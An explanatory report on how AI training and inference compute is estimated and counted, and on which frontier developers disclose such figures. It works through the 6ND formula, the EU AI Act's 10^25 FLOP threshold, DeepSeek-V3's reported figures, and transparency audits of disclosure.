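# What Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Training Compute and Inference Budgets

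## Training compute, inference budgets and access to models

Compute is the arithmetic that computers perform to build and run AI models. Developers use it first for training, which turns a large collection of text or other data into a working model, and then for inference, which produces the model's answers. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. A single answer takes almost no compute by comparison, but users ask for many answers, and a developer can also let a model work longer on a hard question. Anyone comparing AI models would like to know both amounts. Frontier AI developers, the companies with the most capable models of their time, publish them for some models and keep them private for others.

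The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Many papers write FLOPs for the count and FLOPS for the rate, so the reader has to go by context. NVIDIA gives the peak rate of its H100, a widely used AI chip, as 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one.

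A parameter, also called a weight, is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A token is the piece of text that a language model handles at one step, often a short word or part of a longer one. Token size varies with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the average token holds 3.94 characters of English with Llama 3's tokenizer, compared with 3.17 with Llama 2's.

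Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, counted under a stated rule because developers can include or exclude items such as failed runs. Inference compute is the compute the trained model uses to produce output. An inference budget is the limit on inference compute for a task, which testers may set in tokens, attempts, time or money.

### Training compute from parameters and tokens

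*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gave the estimate of compute that most of the field still uses. It applies to transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, and in its simplest form to dense transformers, which use every parameter to process every token. A forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

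Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the parameters so as to reduce the error. *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on an open-weight coding model, contains a short derivation of the cost. At each layer the computer has to calculate one set of gradients (rates of change of the error) for the weights and another for the layer's inputs, and each set takes about as much work as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore costs about 4N and the two passes together 6N. Training on D tokens costs

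C ≈ 6 × N × D

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, 3.8 × 10^25, in its paper, so it probably calculated the figure with this formula rather than measuring it on its chips.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the tokens before it. This work grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because their texts, at 1,024 tokens, were short relative to the width of their models. *CWM* derives it as 6 × S × d × L FLOP per training token, where S is the length of the text, d the model's internal width and L the number of layers. With Meta's values for Llama 3.1 405B (d = 16,384 and L = 126), attention adds about 4% to 6N at a length of 8,192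 tokens and about two thirds at 131,072. Meta trained on long texts only for roughly the last 800 billion tokens, so attention adds little to the total. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) did the fuller calculation and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which they say differs from the simple formula's result by about 6%. The constant 6 is also a convention. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 and adopts 6.

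Using the wrong N is a worse mistake. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for any one token. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B, as its name indicates, has 300 billion parameters in total and 47 billion active, so using the total in the formula would overstate the compute more than sixfold.

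### Training compute from hardware

The other method requires no knowledge of the model at all. The European Commission (2025) sets it out beside the first in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models:

compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a large public database of AI models, considers 30–50% typical of large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20–60%.

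Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one NVIDIA V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit number format, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30%. Multiplying these figures gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Only the chip-days came from OpenAI. The number format matters as much as the utilisation because a wrong guess about the format doubles or halves the estimate, as the H100's two peak rates show.

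Meta reports training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, each achieving about 400 trillion FLOP/s, or 41% of peak, in the main configuration. At that rate, the full cluster performs about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second and would need about 67 days of continuous running to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That seems plausible, since Meta's account of breakdowns covers a 54-day stretch of the run.

The two methods agree well when the inputs are good. Meta published enough about an earlier model, Llama 2 70B, for Epoch AI to try both. Epoch AI estimated 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from parameters and tokens. According to Erben and colleagues, the results typically differ by no more than a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses.

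Sources differ on which method to prefer. Epoch AI prefers counting operations because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, arguing that it works for any training technique and that reporting chip use reveals less than reporting model architecture and dataset size. Outsiders seldom have a choice, because they depend on whichever inputs have become public.

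### Inference compute

Producing text takes only the forward pass, which uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B therefore uses about 810 billion FLOP for each token, and about 4 × 10^14 for a reply of 500 tokens. Training used 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the model would have to process about 47 trillion tokens, three times its training data, for its inference compute to equal its training compute.

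A task can take more compute than the length of its visible answer suggests, for several reasons. The model also has to process the prompt, which can be long. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites averages of about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 response tokens per request on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. Repeated attempts add more compute. If a model with N parameters makes R attempts of D tokens each, the total is 2 × R × N × D FLOP, and *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses this formula for sampling a model repeatedly until it solves a problem. Attention also adds compute, especially in long contexts. Using the formula in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* and Llama 3.1 405B's published dimensions, a token at the end of a 131,072-token context takes about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP for attention alone, more than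 the 0.8 × 10^12 for the weights.

These calculations all require N, the number of active parameters. OpenRouter reports traffic of about 2 trillion tokens a day, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* converts this to 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day by assuming 100 billion active parameters, a deliberately high figure. At 20 billion, the same traffic would require 8 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The accuracy of the FLOP estimate therefore depends on the assumed parameter count, even though the token count is measured.

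OpenAI's GPT-4o presents the same problem for a single model. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimates its total size at 100 to 400 billion parameters and assumes that a quarter of them are active at a time, so generating one token takes 50 to 200 billion FLOP. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to infer the parameter counts of closed models from how much factual knowledge they hold. Without parameter counts, token counts can be used to roughly compare the compute of different uses of the same model, since twice the tokens takes about twice the compute as long as the context stays short, but they can't be used to compare two closed models.

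### Four access regimes

What outsiders can find out about a model depends a good deal on how the developer lets people use it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contains a similar scale. Four categories of access are enough for questions about compute.

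Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weights model and run it, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. A paid interface keeps the parameters on the developer's servers, and customers send requests through a chat application or through an API, which connects their own software to the model. Anthropic's Claude 4 is an example. Restricted access is limited to outsiders the developer chooses. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) lists the likely ones as governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors, industry partners and researchers. Models for internal use only, as Google's Flamingo was, are unavailable to anyone outside the company. A model is usually called closed if the developer keeps its parameters, so the term covers every regime except open weights.

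| Access regime | Parameters (total and active) | Training tokens | Chips, time and utilisation | Tokens used on a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Visible in the downloaded files | Only if the developer states them | Only if the developer states them | Visible in full to anyone who runs the model |
| Paid interface | Only if the developer states them | Only if the developer states them | Only if the developer states them | Usually visible to API customers, for their own requests |
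| Restricted access | Only if the developer states or shares them | Only if the developer states or shares them | Only if the developer states or shares them | Visible at most to the chosen outsiders |
| Internal use only | Only if the developer states them | Only if the developer states them | Only if the developer states them | Not visible |

Open weights supply only one of the inputs to the training formulas, because the finished parameters do not show how many tokens or chips were used to train them. *UberWeb* (2026) includes 6ND calculations for about a dozen openly available models. Its figure for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, relies on Alibaba's statement that it trained the model on 36 trillion tokens.

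Hardware details are even scarcer. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database, 64% have an entry for parameters, 38% for training compute, 23% for the number of chips, 15% for training time and 2% for utilisation. Some of these entries are Epoch AI's own estimates, so developers themselves have disclosed less than this.

### Disclosed, estimated and absent figures

A disclosed figure is one the developer states, such as Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. An estimated figure is one outsiders have worked out. Epoch AI, for example, calculated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 from secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. A figure is absent when neither the developer nor anyone else has supplied one. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models it believed to exceed 10^25 FLOP included OpenAI's o3 but left the number blank. Epoch AI often infers a missing figure from a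 model's test scores, but it judged that this would not work for o3, which uses extra inference compute to reach its scores.

Estimates vary widely in quality. The figure for Qwen3-8B is an estimate, but it follows from two known inputs and can't be far wrong. The estimate for GPT-4 is much less certain. Epoch AI grades its entries as "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within 10) or "Speculative" (within about 30), and its documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of "Speculative". Even without a specific figure, some inference may be possible. Epoch AI judged that o3's training compute was probably above 10^25, given OpenAI's existing models and available hardware.

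### Who uses the figures

Forecasters fit trends to training compute figures. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and people who expect continued growth in compute to bring further progress start from numbers like this. Investors see these figures too, for example in a 2025 report by the investment firm BOND, which reused Epoch AI's data and noted that training compute usually tracks performance closely but does not measure it directly.

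Evaluators need to know how much inference compute a model used so they can tell whether it scored higher because it is better or because it had more attempts or more time. Buyers have a similar need, because a customer who will pay for one attempt at each question learns little from a score based on a hundred attempts per question.

Regulators use training compute to decide which models deserve closer attention, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The disclosed figure for Inflection-2, a 2023 model from Inflection AI, is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so whether it exceeds a 10^25 threshold depends on rounding and on what its developer counted.

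## What a training compute figure includes

To apply the formulas for training compute, someone must first decide which operations to count. Besides the main training run, developers of modern models try out designs, use other models to write training text, and train some models only to teach or grade the main one. They also often start from parameters that already exist. Two developers could do identical work and calculate correctly but report different numbers because only one counted these items.

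Several organisations have proposed rules for what to count as training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, published its recommendations in an *Issue Brief*. The European Commission attached its own list to its July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues proposed another in their study for the Joint Research Centre. All three leave out a good deal, and critics of the Forum's approach want a much broader account.

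### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Training compute figures always include pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then adapts the model by fine-tuning it on example answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

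Everyone counts the parameter updates in post-training too, but in reinforcement learning the model also has to generate the answers it learns from, which is inference. Applying 6ND to the training tokens leaves out this inference. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, so counting both raises the figure by a third if the developer trains on every answer. If the developer keeps only one answer in four, the model generates four tokens for each one used in training, and the total per training token is 8N + 6N = 14N, more than twice what the formula gives.

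Erben and colleagues use a more extreme example, AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP, so counting only parameter updates would omit more than 99% of the compute. They would count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would include the search because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the version of the program that generated them. The Commission would probably include the search too, since its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

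### Synthetic data, teachers and reward models

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. A developer can generate it once and use it for many models, which makes the compute used to generate it harder to assign to any one of them. Epoch AI puts the compute used to generate synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, at about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

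The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data and treat it like text written by people, although they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation as an activity to count. Epoch AI's estimates include pretraining and post-training but not synthetic data generation, so a figure from its database can be lower than the one a developer would calculate under the Commission's guidelines.

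In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". This takes compute to train the teacher, run it to produce the outputs, and train the student. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. The Commission lets the developer leave out the compute for training the teacher. Erben and colleagues also leave it out but count the compute for running the teacher. The Forum has no specific rule on distillation, but it defines a model as something trained together at least in part, which seems to exclude a separate teacher from the count.

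The Commission also excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Some disputes about helper models concern trivial amounts of compute. Erben and colleagues calculated the compute for one step in the training of Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In that step, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, with a frozen copy of itself as a reference. The step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model. But reward models can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI describes developers generating perhaps millions of answers to build one, and reports that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

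### Abandoned branches, recomputation and existing base models

Developers often start versions of a model that they later drop. The Frontier Model Forum excludes these versions because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. The Commission excludes compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans, and Erben and colleagues think of experiments that yield such lessons as advancing the field in general. Leaving this compute out makes sense if the figure is meant to describe the finished model, but less sense if it is meant to describe the effort behind the model, since an experiment that uncovers a better training method may contribute more than the same FLOP used in the final run.

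To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2N FLOP per token to the usual 6N, an increase of a third. Both the Forum and the Commission exclude recomputation because it doesn't improve the model. The 6ND formula already leaves it out. Because the chips spend time on recomputation, a hardware estimate includes it unless the utilisation rate excludes it.

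The largest disagreement is about parameters that already exist. Suppose a developer takes ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, and builds a mixture of experts from them. The Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights the developer integrates, which gives 10^26 before any further training. The Forum also counts all of this compute if the developer trains the combined model further. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new capabilities. They concede that a developer could hide FLOP under this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

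| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates in pretraining and post-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | No specific rule | Counted unless the data is public | Left out if reusable |
| Training a teacher model | No specific rule | Left out | Left out, but running it counts |
| Training a reward model | No specific rule | Left out | Usually left out |
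| Abandoned branches | Left out | Left out if only people learn from them | Left out |
| Recomputation | Left out | Left out | No specific rule |
| Several existing models built into one | All counted if trained further together | All counted | Largest one counted |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the total by under 5% | Error of up to 30% | Minor techniques totalling under 20% |

The permitted error alone can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30% of the reported number, so a developer could report anything from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 10^25. Estimates also vary by method. Erben and colleagues examined 23 cases and found that the hardware and parameter estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They therefore recommend that developers report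 both and that regulators use the geometric mean.

### Broad and narrow accounting

Critics of the Forum's rules argue that these would let developers strategically keep substantial parts of their work out of regulatory oversight. They object to excluding recomputation and discarded branches, to counting only what a developer has trained end to end, and to letting the method of calculation vary with the context. They start from development as a whole, which they define as curating data, training models, creating scaffolding (the software around a model) and testing systems, but not human labour, operations or hardware purchases. They also want standards and thresholds updated regularly because training methods keep changing.

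Distillation shows how large the omission could be. A company could train a teacher with 10^26 FLOP, keep it for internal use and release only a student. At DistilBERT's ratio, training the student would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the European threshold, and under the Commission's list the teacher's training would not count towards that threshold. DistilBERT was a small model from an earlier period, so its ratio may not apply to current models, but the student's figure would exclude the teacher's compute at any ratio. Still, the AI Act also allows regulators to classify a model as posing systemic risk when its compute is below the threshold.

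The case for narrow rules is partly practical. A regulator can check one training run against chip logs, but it can hardly tell from a dataset which sentences a model wrote, let alone which model. The developer may not know either, and if it buys answers from a closed model, it can't calculate the FLOP used to generate them without the model's parameter count. Erben and colleagues add that a rule should treat companies the same whether they generate their data in-house or obtain the same data elsewhere.

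Broad rules also risk counting the same compute more than once. If one teacher model trains ten students, counting its full compute toward each student includes it ten times in the industry total. Dividing the teacher's compute by ten avoids this but makes each student's figure depend on how many others the company trains. Similarly, adding up the compute of two merged models overstates the gain, because merging usually brings diminishing returns.

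Excluding the compute used to make a model safer from the training figure would avoid giving developers a reason to use less of it. But Erben and colleagues advise against using a technique's purpose to decide whether its compute counts, since safety training can also make a model more capable and the two are often hard to separate.

Narrow and broad counts of training compute are both reasonable, because they serve different purposes. Counting abandoned experiments mostly adds noise to predictions of what a finished model can do, and would make a wasteful company look more capable than an efficient one. But the items a narrow count leaves out matter a great deal when judging what it takes to develop such a model, or whether a company has arranged its work to stay under a threshold. An itemised figure would serve both purposes better than a single total published without its counting rule.

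### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) reports 2.664 million NVIDIA H800 chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle and 5,000 for post-training, or 2.788 million in all. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million. DeepSeek says this figure covers only the model's official training and excludes prior research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one component to see what difference it makes.

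The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the European threshold. With the total parameter count, the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, far above it.

The chip-hours provide a check on the FLOP figure. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by 2.664 million chip-hours gives an average of about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same peak rates but slower links between chips. The average is 35% of its 16-bit peak, or 17% of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy multiplication but kept attention and some other operations at higher precision, so neither percentage is a true utilisation rate.

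The Forum describes the hardware method as multiplying chip time by peak speed, with no allowance for utilisation. It considers the architectural formula more precise and often preferable, but accepts both methods as valid. The two methods give very different estimates for DeepSeek-V3.

| What goes into the figure | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, from active parameters and tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
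| All three reported stages, scaled up by chip-hours | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| The three stages plus the published ablation runs | about 4 × 10^24 |
| All reported chip-hours at the 16-bit peak rate | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| All reported chip-hours at the 8-bit peak rate | 2.0 × 10^25 |

The allowance for ablations is a rough estimate based on the experiments DeepSeek describes. The largest compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on models of about 230 billion parameters and 0.9 trillion tokens. Each run had around 21 billion active parameters and would have taken about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. With the other published comparisons, the total is roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a fifth of the pretraining compute, or somewhat less if several comparisons shared a baseline model. DeepSeek presumably also ran many experiments that the paper does not describe.

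Post-training is harder to classify. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1, its reasoning model, to write solutions to problems in mathematics, code and logic. It trained specialist models to turn these solutions into better examples, then filtered the output. For creative writing and simple questions, it used an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. The cost table has a single entry of 5,000 hours for post-training and no separate lines for these steps. Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to generate this data would count, including compute for rejected answers, as long as the data stayed private. DeepSeek built the released R1 on V3's base model. If the internal R1 had the same base, a rule that counted all the compute behind V3's training data would count V3's pretraining twice.

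Many readers mistook DeepSeek's dollar figure for the cost of developing the model. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million for DeepSeek with about $100 million for GPT-4o and calls DeepSeek cost-efficient, as if the two sums covered the same things. It also attributes the chip-hours to an updated version from March 2025, although DeepSeek had published them for the original model three months earlier.

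*DeepResearchEval* (2026), which presents an automated system for checking the reports of AI research assistants, contains the opposite mistake. The system correctly rejected a claim that training took "2,788M" chip-hours, a thousandfold error. But it also described the $5.6 million as a community estimate that did not appear in DeepSeek's paper. The paper does report the figure, along with the assumed price and the exclusions. Denain and Wu explain in an article for Epoch AI that the final run is only the last step in a long process of exploration, and that developing a model costs much more than that run alone.

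### Adding reasoning training to pretraining

Even a complete and accurate total can be misleading, because a FLOP of one kind of training may improve a model much more than a FLOP of another. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, makes this argument about reasoning training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to work through hard problems at length. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, so counting every FLOP equally made little difference.

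Their main example compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 at its high setting. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. They estimate that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and argue that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

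The example is weaker than it looks because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and the compute figures are Epoch AI's guesses. o1 also reasons for longer before it answers, so some of the improvement comes from inference compute rather than training.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which also learned to reason at length, is better documented. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that those steps used a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which brings the total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year at the time, so an increase of that size was equivalent to about six weeks of growth. The two totals alone would not suggest how much the models differ.

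In 2025 Epoch AI and its co-writers reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. That pace could not last, because reasoning training that started at a tenth of pretraining compute would have caught up within four to seven months and could then grow only about as fast as developers' total supply of chips. A more recent chart in Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, drawn from Epoch AI's database, runs to August 2026. It shows total training compute at the frontier still growing exponentially but does not separate reasoning training from pretraining.

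Epoch AI and its co-writers think regulators should keep training compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests. Auditors can check compute after training, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the companies that spend the most on it. Even this limited use depends on the total covering most of the compute that makes a model capable. The usual total covers less of that compute as developers rely more on teacher models, synthetic data and reward models.

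## Which developers report compute, by type of access and over time

Few developers publish even the usual training compute total, though how few depends on what counts as reporting. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on their own statements, and only two had given a training compute figure for their flagship model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) accepted any usable figure, regardless of who had calculated it, and had one for 43 of 62 models. Most of the difference comes from open-weight models, whose developers rarely state a FLOP total but often publish enough information for others to calculate it.

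### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index is an annual assessment of AI companies by researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere, first published in October 2023. It consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. The 2025 edition covers flagship models as of May 2025. Nine of its indicators concern compute:

- FLOP used in the final training run
- FLOP used in the whole project, including experiments
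- duration of the final run
- type and number of chips
- provider of the chips
- energy used
- carbon emitted
- water used
- division of compute among the company's teams

The standard is lenient about precision. A FLOP figure needs only one significant digit, and the company may estimate it if it describes the method. A company that rents its chips can earn the energy point by explaining what its cloud provider has not told it. The hardware indicator is stricter, since a company that names the type of chip but not how many it used gets no point.

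Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven agreed. The researchers wrote the reports for six others from public documents, with an AI agent searching in parallel. Two people scored every indicator independently, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could dispute them or add information, which raised the average total score by almost ten points.

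| Developer | Flagship model | Access | Compute score | Indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open weights | 100% | All nine |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Paid interface | 100% | All nine |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open weights | 44% | Duration, hardware, provider, division among teams |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open weights | 22% | Hardware, provider |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open weights | 22% | Provider, carbon |
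| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open weights | 11% | Provider |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Paid interface | 11% | Provider |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Paid interface | 11% | Provider |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Paid interface | 11% | Provider |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Paid interface | 0% | None |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Paid interface | 0% | None |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Paid interface | 0% | None |
| OpenAI | o3 | Paid interface | 0% | None |

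The developers earned 30 of a possible 117 points, an average of 26%. IBM and Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, earned 18 of the 30. Any comparison of open-weight and closed developers therefore depends heavily on how these two are classified, and each group includes one of them.

| Points earned on compute | Open-weight developers | Closed developers |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 companies | 18 of 45 (40%) | 12 of 72 (17%) |
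| Without IBM and Writer | 9 of 36 (25%) | 3 of 63 (5%) |
| Without IBM, Writer and the provider indicator | 5 of 32 (16%) | 0 of 56 (0%) |

The provider indicator is very easy to meet. Amazon, Google and xAI each earned their only compute point by disclosing that they run their own data centres, which is widely known. Without that indicator, the seven closed developers other than Writer would have no compute points. The open-weight developers would do better, with five points left, but three of those are DeepSeek's.

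Companies that wrote their own reports could include information they had not published elsewhere, which probably helped IBM and Writer. Self-reporting does not explain the zero scores, since OpenAI wrote its own report and still scored zero on compute, while DeepSeek came third with a report the researchers wrote.

IBM and Writer are the only two companies that stated the FLOP of the final training run, 5.7 × 10^23 for IBM and 1.2 × 10^24 for Writer. Neither trains models near the frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about 67 times as much compute as IBM's model and 32 times as much as Writer's. Wan and colleagues compared the scores they gave developers with Epoch AI's compute estimates and concluded that developers are most opaque about the models thought to have used the most compute.

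The Index has one more indicator on inference, which requires developers to disclose the compute and time a model needs for a specified task on specified hardware. Again, only IBM and Writer met it. Readers could not use this figure to work out the inference budget behind a published test score, because it covers only the specified task.

### Two full sets of figures

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has published the scored reports for each company, so outsiders can check whether the disclosed figures agree with one another.

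According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM trained Granite 3.0 8B for 832,102 H100-hours at a measured 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP per chip-hour, and multiplying the two gives its total of 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP. That rate is about 190 trillion FLOP/s, or 19% of the chip's 16-bit peak, just below Erben and colleagues' range of 20–60%. IBM also reports 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole Granite 3.0 family, including all experiments, explaining that most experiments served every model in the family. Pretraining took only 16% of IBM's compute, and the largest share, 37%, went to choosing the training data mixture.

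IBM says it used 768 chips over 120 days, which would be 2.2 million chip-hours, not 832,102. The run may have paused or shared the cluster with other work.

Writer's figures are harder to believe. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer applies the 6ND formula to 50 billion active parameters and 4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It also reports about 340,000 chip-hours for the same run. Together, these figures imply 9.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or 99% of the H100's 16-bit peak, when 30–50% is typical. If Writer trained in an 8-bit format, which has a higher peak, the same rate would be a believable 50% or so, but only if every chip was an H100. Writer says in one answer that it used only H100s, but in another it describes a mixture of H100s and older, slower A100s.

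Including experiments, Writer's total is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times the compute of the final run. Yet Writer told the Index's researchers that the model cost $7–8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for R&D. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $6 million buys 3 million chip-hours. To perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in those chip-hours, each chip would have to run at 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, well above the H100's 8-bit peak. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, unless Writer paid far less than the market price.

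Writer still received full marks for compute because a point requires a figure and a method, but the figures don't have to agree. A perfect score on the Index is therefore stronger evidence that a company is willing to publish than of how much compute it used.

### Costa's audit of 62 models

Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from trends in compute and capability, but instead audited whether public records could support such a forecast. The audit covers 62 systems released by 12 August 2026, 35 open-weight and 27 closed. Many of the compute figures are outsiders' estimates, because they come mainly from Epoch AI and from Our World in Data, a statistics website that republishes Epoch AI's series.

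All 35 open-weight systems have a compute figure, compared with eight of the 27 closed ones. None of the closed systems released in 2026 has one.

Costa measured capability by the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then works out the task length, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR has measured 26 of the 62 systems. All 26 are closed, and only seven of them also have a compute figure.

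| | METR time horizon | No METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | 7 (all closed) | 36 (35 open-weight, 1 closed) |
| No compute figure | 19 (all closed) | 0 |

The totals imply that few systems have both a training compute figure and a METR time horizon. All 19 systems without a compute figure have a time horizon, while all the open-weight systems have a compute figure but no time horizon. A plot of METR's results against training compute would have only seven points, which creates statistical problems discussed under "Why non-random gaps mislead trends and forecasts".

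The separation is partly due to how Costa chose the sample. Costa selected systems that had the records needed for the analysis, or that were important and had public release information. An obscure open-weight model with no compute figure was unlikely to be included, so 35 out of 35 can't be treated as a disclosure rate. In Epoch AI's much larger database, which covers both kinds of model, only 38% of entries have a training compute figure.

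The result for closed models in 2026 is more informative. The sample contains none with a compute figure, although an analyst looking for systems with both kinds of record had every reason to include one. Such a model may have existed outside the sample, and Costa lists four known systems that the audit left out.

### Stated totals and calculable totals

DeepSeek shows how a model can fail one study's test and pass the other's. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a zero for the compute of the final run because it never stated a FLOP total, but notes that the total could be estimated from the published chip-hours. It could also be estimated from the published parameter and token counts of R1's base model, V3.

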